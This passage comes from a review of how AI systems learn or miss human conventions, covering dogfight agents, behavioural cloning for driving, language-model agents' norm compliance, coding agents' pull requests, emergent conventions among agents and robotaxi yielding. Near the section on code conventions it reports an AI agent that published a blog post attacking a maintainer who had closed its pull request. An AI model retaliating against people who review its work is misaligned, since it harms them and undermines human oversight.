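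These rules are written down, but the simulation did not require them, so the agent arguably did not break them. Defense News confirms that the agents had not yet trained to follow safety guidelines or combat training rules, so I think the contest does not show that the agent was unable to learn them. But omitting a cost has this effect, because an agent that gains by shooting first has no reason to keep its distance unless something in the reward or the simulation gives it one. If the simulated aircraft left no dangerous debris, charging at the enemy may have been a good tactic there and a poor one in a real fight. The simulation also gave Heron's agent perfect information about both aircraft, as Aviation Today (2020) notes, which no pilot has in combat.

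Later agents taught themselves in billions of simulations that did include rules of engagement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An official update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team developed new ways to train agents to comply with safety requirements and combat training rules, and to test whether they did. Agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

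The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes, at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots on board never had to take over. The Debrief quotes Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, as saying that the agents had not violated the training rules. The rules presumably restrict head-on attacks but not every head-on pass. The people who ran the programme are the source for this clean record, and the agents' aircraft had its own safety features, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributed.

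The contrast between 2020 and 2023 suggests that adding missing rules to training can fix this kind of problem, at least in a closely supervised test. But the engineers could look these rules up, whereas the ACAS X team had to work out part of what was missing by studying individual encounters.

### Whether controllers accept advice unlike their own

The ACAS X team tuned its system assuming that pilots trust advice that fits their expectations. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested a similar idea on air traffic controllers. They use the term strategic conformance for how closely a system's way of solving a problem matches that of the person it advises. They first reported the experiment in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013), and Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017) gives a fuller account.

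Sixteen controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, first resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft by hand. Later they resolved the same conflicts with advice that seemed to come from an automated system. Half of the advisories actually repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half repeated a colleague's solution, which was different but also safe. The researchers rotated the maps and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers reported not recognising their own solutions.

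The controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of the advisories that matched their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of those that did not. They also responded faster to the matching ones, taking 4.9 seconds on average rather than 5.9. Since both kinds of advice would have kept the aircraft apart, the experiment is good evidence that people can reject workable advice because it differs from what they would do. Yet the controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions. They may not always solve the same conflict the same way, or they may dislike taking advice from a machine.

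A follow-up with Swedish controllers examined these explanations but found a much weaker effect. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn report that nine trainees accepted 77.8 per cent of advisories that matched their own solutions and 66.7 per cent of those that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, matching or not. Some participants said they accepted advice they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate can hide a mismatch. The researchers also told the experienced group that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The solutions were the same in both conditions, but the participants rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer.

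In a larger experiment, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested three kinds of advice on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). One kind was modelled on each controller's own solutions, another on those of the group, and the third was optimised to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one scenario in Italy, but least with it in one in Sweden.

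Part of the explanation seems to be the distance each system tried to keep between aircraft. The optimised advice aimed for 6.6 nautical miles in that Italian scenario and 10.5 in the Swedish one, and controllers whose usual margin was closer to the system's generally responded better to it. Explaining the advice in more detail did not make controllers more likely to accept it overall. For those who preferred a different margin, the explanation may have made the difference easier to see. The personal models were also based on only six solutions per scenario, and most controllers' solutions varied.

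These experiments measured individual habits more than shared conventions. In the Swedish follow-up, most controllers followed a consistent pattern, but the patterns differed, with some turning an aircraft behind the other and some turning it in front. A system could therefore match one controller's habits and still surprise another. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest that a new system could start with advice close to each controller's own solutions and move towards better ones as trust develops. They also warn that personalised advice may not suit air traffic control, because a controller taking over from a colleague has to understand what that colleague was doing and why.

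## What copying human behaviour picks up and what it misses

Engineers can train a policy to copy what people do instead of listing what people expect. If drivers in the recordings wait for whoever reached the gap first, a policy that copies them well will wait too, even if no engineer thought of that convention.

Given *N* recorded pairs of a situation *s* and a person's action *a*, behavioural cloning adjusts the policy π to minimise the loss

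*L*(π) = −(1/*N*) Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. The loss is zero if every recorded action gets a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Suppose that in situations that look the same to the policy, drivers went 70 times out of 100 and waited 30 times. The loss is then lowest when the policy goes with probability 0.7. A well-trained imitator therefore reproduces how often people did something, given what it can observe, and may know nothing about why they did it.

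*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from the robotaxi company Waymo, compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. The policies in the table trained on the most difficult tenth of the recordings, then drove in simulation. A test counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. Progress is the distance the car covered as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

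| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of tests | Failures, all tests | Progress, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Behavioural cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Lu and colleagues used a reward that covered only collisions and leaving the road. They warn that a policy trained on reward alone may be technically safe but struggle to make progress where it has to coordinate with others and follow driving conventions. They also examined 40 failures from each of two policies. The policy that combined cloning with reward had strayed into another lane or merged badly in seven of its failures, while the policy that imitated people in simulation had done so in none. The sample is small, but it suggests that copying preserved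 some lane habits that the reward left out. Because the other cars replayed recorded paths, the tests could not show whether human drivers would have understood either policy.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

A cloned policy learns from situations that people got into. A small mistake may take it into a situation that no recorded driver was in, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on how these mistakes add up. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Over *T* steps, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²ε.

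*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the quadratic growth in errors comes from a worst-case assumption that the policy never recovers from its first mistake. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and the policy then gets all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from that point wrong. With one mistake per thousand decisions, the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the errors. If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, the figures would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

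Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to let the policy drive, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data and train again. The gap in performance between the policy and the expert then grows in proportion to *T*, if the expert could recover from a wrong action within a few steps.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that error in ordinary cloning with the logarithmic loss above grows only linearly if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses one policy for every time step, and its class of policies includes the expert's. If the expert's actions vary, growth can be quadratic again unless mistakes are recoverable. Driving may not meet these conditions, because human drivers do vary and a policy that cannot see what they reacted to may be unable to represent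 their behaviour.

Recent driving models do worse from positions they have reached themselves than from positions human drivers reached. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 269 turns in simulators built from real recordings. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded positions, the four models with a score planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully. When the six models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 36 per cent on average, while the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent. One model's plans left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3 per cent of frames when it started from human positions inside a junction, and in 12 per cent when it started from positions it had reached itself.

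Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles for which the model was at fault, so most of them had little to do with conventions. But another driver can misread a small error in position. If an imitator drifts toward the centre of a bottleneck by mistake, the oncoming driver may think it is going first and brake. The imitator then has to deal with a stopped car where the recorded drivers had met a moving one.

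Training on situations the policy reaches by itself helps a lot. Gao and colleagues raised a lane-keeping model's pass rate on one simulator's turns from 19 to 51 per cent with recordings, and then to 76 per cent with DAgger. In *OPTED* (2026), training on a policy's own drives raised one policy's score from 26.5 to 41.8 per cent and another's from 3.9 to 37.1, and beat further behavioural cloning with the same training budget.

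People can label only so many situations by hand, so these corrections also have to come from other sources. *OPTED* uses a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, which reflects a human convention only if its own training supplied it. When a model has drifted from the recorded drive, *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) trains it to predict what the human driver did next in the recording. That makes sense if the car has wandered within its lane. But if the car reaches a bottleneck two seconds late, the oncoming driver may have taken the delay as an offer to wait, and the recorded driver's next move may no longer be right.

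### Actions tied to the wrong cue

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on and pays less attention to the pedestrian who made the driver brake. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy does not brake until the light comes on. A policy that cannot see the dashboard drives better.

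In one experiment in a realistic video-game world, a policy given the car's recent positions predicted human actions better than a policy without them. But when the two policies drove, the one given the recent positions covered just over half the distance the other did, with about twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common form of this problem, in which the policy learns to repeat its previous action.

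Suppose a driver waits at a bottleneck for five seconds and then goes, and the recording has ten decisions a second. The first 49 decisions are to wait and the fiftieth is to go. A policy that always repeats its last action predicts 98 per cent of these decisions correctly but never gets through the gap.

A convention makes it hard to tell whether a policy has learned the cue people respond to or another cue that occurs with it. Drivers may enter a gap because the oncoming car has slowed, but their own car is usually already rolling by then. As long as everyone follows the convention, the two cues occur together, and a policy can rely on either. Only recordings in which the oncoming driver fails to slow could separate them, and these are rarer the more reliably people follow the convention.

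De Haan and colleagues address the problem by training one policy that can ignore any chosen set of its inputs. They then find out which set works by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the policy act and measuring its reward. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers blame the shift to unfamiliar situations instead of confusion about causes. The paper considers the problem a standing hazard whatever it is called, because researchers have needed either a separate fix for each case or the burdensome step of asking an expert during training.

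### Two towns with opposite conventions

An imitator can also copy everyone accurately without following anyone's convention. Suppose that when two cars meet at a narrow gap, the car going uphill goes first in one hill town, and the car going downhill goes first in another. Everyone follows the local convention, so every recorded meeting goes smoothly. Half the recordings come from each town, but nothing in them shows which town, so the imitator cannot tell which convention applies.

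In the combined data, a driver going uphill went first half the time. If the policy goes first with probability *q*, its average loss is −½ log *q* − ½ log(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = ½, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. More recordings from the same two towns would not lower this minimum, and neither would corrections from drivers in both towns, since they would disagree in the same proportions.

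The imitator then meets a local driver in the first town:

| | Imitator goes (half the time) | Imitator waits (half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator uphill, local driver waits | Smooth | Stall |
| Imitator downhill, local driver goes | Clash | Smooth |

If the imitator is uphill as often as downhill, a quarter of its meetings are clashes and a quarter are stalls. The same is true in the second town. When the imitator meets a copy of itself and each chooses independently, both go a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time, so half of those meetings fail too.

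If 80 per cent of the recordings come from the first town, the imitator fails in 20 per cent of its meetings with drivers there, 80 per cent of those in the second town and 32 per cent of those with a copy of itself. If it always takes the more likely action, it never fails in the first town or with its copies, but it fails every time in the second town. Testing it only with copies would then hide the problem, as happens with self-play.

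Real encounters between drivers involve more than one decision. When both drivers hesitate, one may creep forward and the other can respond, so a policy that imitates drivers and reacts well could recover from many mismatches. But recordings of smooth encounters give it few examples of how to recover.

Giving the policy more context works better. If the data identify the town, the policy can learn a separate probability for each one, and in this example the loss falls to zero. The policy could also infer the convention by watching other drivers. Suppose people follow the local convention 90 per cent of the time. An observer with no prior information who sees one uphill car go first should be 90 per cent sure of being in the town where uphill cars usually go first, and nearly 99 per cent sure after seeing two. A policy trained on long enough recordings could learn to make this inference without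 being programmed to.

### Whether more data and context are enough

The best evidence that scale improves imitation comes from Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained Waymo models of many sizes on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. In simulation, failures fell roughly as a power law as training compute grew. A test counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The progress criterion would catch some cars that pushed through without a collision when the human driver had waited.

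The curves fitted better with a constant added, so failures may level off above zero. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is due to limits in their data and in what the models could perceive, but it could also reflect real unpredictability in how people drive. Mixed conventions would look like unpredictability to a model that could not tell them apart. The models' input covered only the last five seconds of traffic, too short a period to include how drivers had behaved at the previous bottleneck, although the road layout might help the models identify a place. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which used far less data, found that cloned policies stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes.

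Models seem to recognise places. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6 per cent of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. On test scenes that neither group had seen, models trained on data from separate areas scored 3.4 to 6.1 points out of 100 lower than models trained on the usual data, mainly because they left the road or came too close to other objects. When the researchers left Pittsburgh out of the training data, two models lost about 11 points there and less than one point in other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier found no such drop with another model, on a test that partly used reconstructed views. A model that has memorised a street might also have memorised how people drive on it, but that would not help it in a town outside its training data.

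Moving a policy to another country is harder still. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a policy cloned from Boston drivers reached its destination in 42 per cent of Singapore tests. One cloned from 3,200 Singapore recordings did so in 55 per cent, so that amount of local data helped, but not very much. The Boston policy left the road in 36 per cent of the Singapore tests and collided in about 4 per cent, which suggests that unfamiliar roads caused more of its failures than unfamiliar customs did. The study's measure of realism does not directly assess horns, signals or courtesy gestures.

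Traffic direction shows how much the training data matter. Wang and colleagues' imitator, trained on data from Singapore, kept left in Boston even though it could observe the lanes around it. In recordings from Singapore alone, following the lane always means keeping left, so the policy may have learned to keep left rather than to follow the lane. *TerraZero* (2026) tested a policy trained through self-play, not imitation, using only maps of American cities. In Singapore it scored 0.747 for realism, against 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore, because it had learned to follow the lane layout.

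The most optimistic results come from the British self-driving company Wayve. UKTN (2025) reported in March that Wayve had adapted its model to American roads with 500 hours of local data. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the model's performance approached its level in Britain. By June, Wayve (2025) said that a single model had driven in 90 cities on three continents without tuning for any region, logging more than 10,000 supervised hours, including some in the narrow backstreets of Yokohama. This is good evidence that varied data help a model that imitates people cope with new countries. But hours driven don't measure how often the supervisors stepped in, or whether local drivers had to adjust to the car.

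A company may be able to collect local examples without having people drive its own cars. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, then tested how well the models predicted the Waymo cars' human drivers. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations. All the observations came from places where Waymo's cars already drove, so the experiment did not test whether watching traffic in a new town would teach a model that town's conventions.

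## Language-model agents that know a norm and do not act on it

An imitation policy can learn a convention only from recordings of people following it. A large language model also learns from text in which people explain their customs, complain about those who break them and advise newcomers. A language-model agent therefore starts out knowing far more about human customs than a driving policy trained by imitation does, but it can still fail to notice that a custom applies to its task.

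Models do well when asked about norms directly. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models 30 short stories about norms such as knocking before entering a room, keeping one's place in a queue and offering a seat to an elderly person. The models had to identify the norm, whether anyone had broken it and how others had reacted. The two best models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, answered more than 96 per cent of the questions correctly. The models did worse when the stories came as comic strips. However, the test prompted the models to look for a norm, and they get no such prompt in ordinary work.

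### Ordinary tasks with an unstated norm

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven kinds of task. In each scene, an agent can reach the goal whether it follows or breaks a norm that the instruction doesn't mention. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro served as planners. Each received a first-person picture of the scene, a copy with the objects numbered, a list of possible actions and an instruction. It replied with a sequence of actions, received the result and could plan again, for up to three rounds. The researchers scored only the actions, so a planner got no credit for mentioning a norm and then breaking it.

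In one kind of scene, the instruction is to take a mop and clean a dirty floor. The shortest plan has two actions, picking up the mop and mopping the floor. Following the norm requires a third, putting the mop back where it was. The planners cleaned the floor in 62.7 per cent of 150 trials but never put the mop back.

The researchers ran every scene again with two kinds of hint. A category cue, such as "Please follow traffic rules", reminds the planner of a broad kind of norm without giving the rule. A specific cue states the rule, which in the mop scenes is that people should return used items to their original places. The planners returned the mop in 10.7 per cent of trials with the category cue and in 50 per cent with the specific cue.

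| Norm kept, average of three planners | No cue | Category cue | Specific cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Returning the mop | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Washing a used dish | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Staying out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Giving way to another person | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Joining the back of a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
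| Using the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |

Without a cue, the planners reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of the 1,650 trials but kept the norm in only 24.7 per cent. They did both in 20.3 per cent. In 779 trials, nearly half, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

The category cue is the best evidence that the planners already knew many of these norms. It leaves out the rule, so it can help only a planner that can supply the rule itself, and it raised compliance by 19 points. But it made no difference to dish-washing. In those scenes, the hungry agent eats some bread from the table and breaks the norm if it leaves the dish unwashed. The specific cue says the tableware is public, but the instruction does not, so the planners may have seen no reason to wash the dish.

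Knowing the rule was not always enough either. Stating it barely helped with the crosswalk, perhaps because a planner has to find the crossing in the picture and go there first. Across all tasks, planners given the specific cue both reached the goal and kept the norm in 50.6 per cent of trials. A language model classified the errors. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3 per cent of trials without a cue to 12.5 per cent with the specific one, but failures in which a planner gave up either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. These labels are rough, since a human reviewer agreed with 97 of the 120 checked.

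Zhao and colleagues then compared other kinds of help, using only Gemini 3 Pro.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Norm kept | Goal reached | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific cue | 70.4% | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Description of the scene | 67.1% | 67.5% | 50.2% |
| Cue written by a small trained model | 50.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Category cue | 43.5% | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 24.5% | 83.6% | 23.1% |
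| None | 21.6% | 77.6% | 19.5% |

People wrote the scene descriptions, which point out relevant facts, such as a zebra crossing on the road. These descriptions helped nearly as much as stating the rule. A search program also picked five entries for each scene from a database of more than 150,000 entries about what people expect in particular situations, but these hardly helped. The researchers conclude that planners have more trouble spotting what matters in a scene than obtaining general norms.

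That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the descriptions. Some of them nearly state the norm; in the bedroom scenes, the description includes an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door is open. No one checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so a fault in the search program may explain the result. The small model that wrote cues had trained on 1,100 images of the same eleven kinds of task, with descriptions that included the right norm, so its results do not show that it could identify an unfamiliar norm.

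Stronger models released since these tests may do better, but greater ability at the task did not bring greater compliance here. Without a cue, Gemini 3 Pro reached more goals than the other two planners but followed norms slightly less often than the average of the three.

### Shopping and forum agents

Language models that answer questions about other cultures reasonably well may do much worse when they operate a website. Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* with a benchmark called CASA. Its 1,225 shopping requests and forum questions cover 17 countries, and about half conflict with a local norm. In one, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. The agent should point out that a clock is an unlucky present there, because people associate giving one with a phrase about sending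 someone off to their end.

When GPT-4o answered users directly, it recognised the problem in 18 per cent of the shopping requests and 57 per cent of the forum questions. When it worked as a web agent, it recognised the problem in only about 8 per cent of each. A second test used misleading web pages. For example, the user asked for an unspecified present, and the shop sold only clocks. Agents went along with such pages more than 40 per cent of the time.

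The format may explain part of the drop, since an agent that has to reply with a click or a search has less room to comment on the request. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest, but NormAct found a similar problem in much newer models.

### Code that works but does not fit the project

Software projects are shared workplaces with many conventions of their own. A contributor proposes a change in a pull request, and maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Automated tests can check whether the change works, but usually not whether it follows the project's conventions for naming, layout and documentation.

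The evaluation organisation METR has twice compared whether agents' code passes tests with whether it is ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of the 15 pull requests that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. METR estimated that such pull requests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the 1.3 hours that the original tasks had taken maintainers.

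In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pull requests by AI models, without saying who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness with human changes, since they accepted only 68 per cent of a sample that the projects had already merged. So maintainers do not apply their projects' standards uniformly, and an agent that learned from past decisions would learn from inconsistent examples.

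Not all these rejections were about conventions. Some changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Most of the rest were rejected for code quality, a category that includes ignoring a project's standards and writing needlessly long code. A project's formatting style is a convention in Lewis's sense, since another style would usually have worked as well, but needlessly long code is a fault in any project. METR did not separate these two kinds of rejection. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after feedback.

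This problem seems easier to fix than some of the earlier ones. METR found that most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, was in code quality. Giving agents the norms also helps. Projects write some norms down in contribution guidelines, which the benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) makes available to coding agents. Contributors have to pick up others from existing code. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) collected a project's norms, with the evidence for each and the conditions under which it applies, and gave them to agents. In tests on about 120 tasks, the agents complied more often, including with norms that the task description had left out.

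This works only if the project contains some trace of the norm. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes changes that follow the instructions, match the local style and pass the tests, but break a rule that only an expert in the field would recognise. General knowledge of how programmers behave would not help the agent much. The paper proposes that the team store each change an expert rejects in the project, along with the reason, so that tests can catch the mistake if it recurs.

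METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that documentation and formatting will matter less when agents do the programming. It reasons that agents may need such standards less because they have better memories, type faster and cost less than people, but that the standards generally become more useful as projects grow. And while people still review the code, an agent that ignores their conventions makes more work for them.

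By convention, software maintainers keep some easy tasks for new contributors to learn on, so an agent that completes one solves the stated problem but takes away the exercise. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh, describes a case from February 2026 in which an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. The agent was responding to a request for a small speed improvement that was labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the pull request. The project also had an explicit policy that a human who understands the change must be involved.

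The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity and arguing that maintainers should judge code on its merits. It later apologised. Shambaugh thinks probably no human told it to write the attack, though he did not know who was running it. He had written his reply on the pull request mostly to help future agents that might read the page understand the community's norms. This is a single incident, but it shows that even a label on a task may not be enough for an agent to work out who the task is for.

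### Conventions that form among the agents

Agents that deal mainly with each other can also develop conventions no person chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. At each step, two agents meet at random and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its last five meetings, but its instructions do not mention that it belongs to a group.

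With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth and oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed. The process resembles self-play settling on the left or the right, except that the agents' networks are not trained and only the record of recent meetings changes.

Some letters won much more often than they would have by chance, even where individual agents had shown no preference. The researchers traced how this happens with Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two letters, Q and M. The agents picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first meeting, which is consistent with chance, and about 56 per cent of the time by their third.

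The difference came from how agents reacted to failure. After failing to match twice, once with each letter, an agent switches to M 85 per cent of the time if its last partner played M, but switches to Q only 45 per cent of the time if its last partner played Q. This makes M a little more common, so agents succeed with it more often and then stick with it. A developer who tested a single agent's first choice would find no bias, even though groups of these agents favour M.

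The researchers also tested how firmly a group held to its letter by adding agents that always played the other one. In human experiments, a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. No people took part, so the study does not show what would happen in a group of people and models. But if one agent can sometimes change the whole group's behaviour, it may not be safe to assume that a group of models will keep a convention it has picked up from people.

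### Whether matching behaviour amounts to a norm

Muralidharan and colleagues object to treating this kind of agreement as proof of a norm. Agents may act alike because they share expectations about what one ought to do, but also because acting that way benefits them or because they copy each other. Groups acting for these different reasons look the same from outside, but may respond differently when conditions change.

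The researchers tested their objection with 12 agents in a 20-round public goods game. In groups of four, each agent received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally, so each point contributed earned the group 1.6 points but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. Unlike in the naming game, each agent could gain by keeping points that would have benefited the group more. In most versions of the experiment, agents also reported privately after each round what they thought others typically contributed and what they thought was socially acceptable. These reports correspond roughly to Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations.

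Over time, the agents agreed more closely on both questions, but they agreed more about what others did than about what was acceptable. With three of the four models, agents that had contributed less than they considered acceptable tended to give more in the next round. GPT-4o-mini showed no such pattern, although its agents moved towards what they thought others typically gave. On Bicchieri's account, that looks more like copying others than following a norm. But GPT-4o-mini left the question about what was acceptable blank about a quarter of the time, which makes any link between its answers and its contributions harder to detect.

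Asking the questions raised average contributions with every model, by between 0.58 and 1.39 points. The agents saw their earlier answers when they made later decisions, so an agent might have been keeping to a number it had written down, whatever the group expected. Muralidharan and colleagues do not treat the agents' reports as human-like beliefs.

A convention does not require a sense of obligation, so the objection has less force against the naming game. A letter is a convention there if agents would switch when nearly everyone else did. The experiments with committed minorities test something close to this, because agents that merely liked a letter would keep it when others used a different one. Many groups gave up their letter. But groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started out agreeing on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any pressure, which suggests a built-in preference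 more than a convention.

NormAct's compliance scores have a similar weakness. Some of its norms only forbid an action, so an agent that stands still counts as compliant. For example, an agent trying to get a drink at a friend's house keeps the norm as long as it does not pick anything up. The share of trials in which planners both reached the goal and kept the norm is a better measure, although a planner could still succeed by asking for the drink only because it can't see one.

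## Robotaxis among human drivers

Most of the tests described so far took place in simulators or on recordings. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, deal with real drivers, pedestrians and police officers every day, and bystanders film many of their mistakes. These videos show that odd encounters happen, but not how often. Many of the encounters also have little to do with unwritten conventions. The robotaxi may instead have broken a traffic law or failed to perceive what was in front of it.

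### Giving way

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied how self-driving cars give way in *The Halting Problem*, presented in 2023. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts trying out the cars. Choi reports in *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* that the cars were Waymos and Teslas. The researchers closely examined individual sequences, rather than counting events, to see when one road user yielded to another and how each interpreted the other's movements.

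In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. The table shows what happened next and what each move would usually mean between people.

| What happened | Its usual meaning between people |
|---|---|
| The car slows down as it approaches | You can cross |
| The two adults wave it on | No, you go first |
| The car stops next to them for 11 seconds | I insist |
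| The family starts to cross | Thank you |
| The car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement | I have changed my mind |

The person in the back seat then rolled down the window and apologised, explaining that it was a self-driving car.

The car seems to have detected the family, since it stopped beside them. It may not have recognised the waving, which would be a failure of perception, or it may have recognised the gesture but not used it in deciding what to do. Either way, it broke the tacit convention that a driver who stops for people and waits has offered to let them go first. The law is less helpful here, because drivers must take care not to hit anyone, but in much of the United States pedestrians who cross outside a marked or unmarked crossing are supposed to give way to cars.

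In another video, a car with the right of way at an intersection let five other cars go before it. Choi reports Brown's explanation that the car did not understand the timing of the encounter, including that the other drivers slowed down to show they meant to yield. Writing in The Conversation, the researchers say that the cars in their recordings most often responded to an unusual situation by halting on the road. The situation could be as ordinary as a slightly misplaced traffic cone or a driver slow to enter a four-way stop.

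Stopping can cause problems even when it seems safe, because other people have to interpret it. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that when a self-driving car stops, others cannot tell whether it is yielding to them. At an American four-way stop, where drivers generally go in the order they arrived, a long pause looks like an offer to let someone else go first. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes cars that stop, take a very long time to decide, and then set off at the same time as someone else, so they have to stop again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who films self-driving shuttle buses, says that human interaction has no "time-out mode".

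The YouTube study is good evidence that these failures occur and of how they unfold, but it can't show how common they are, because people choose which drives to film and upload, and they have less reason to share uneventful ones. The footage is also more than three years old. By late 2025, some observers were complaining of the opposite fault. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop in San Francisco that set off together with the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn. Human drivers often do this because the neighbouring car shields them from cross traffic. The reporter took the move for impatience, but the car may have picked up a local custom.

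### Robotaxis that meet each other

A hesitant robotaxi usually gets through because a human driver loses patience and goes, or backs up to make room. In October 2026, a bystander in Austin, Texas, filmed an encounter in which none of the vehicles had a human driver. *无人驾驶名场面* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that a Waymo met a Zoox, a box-shaped robotaxi made by an Amazon subsidiary, head-on in a narrow street with cars parked along both sides. A Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, was also involved. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward without giving way, while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room. After several moves back and forth, they were still stuck.

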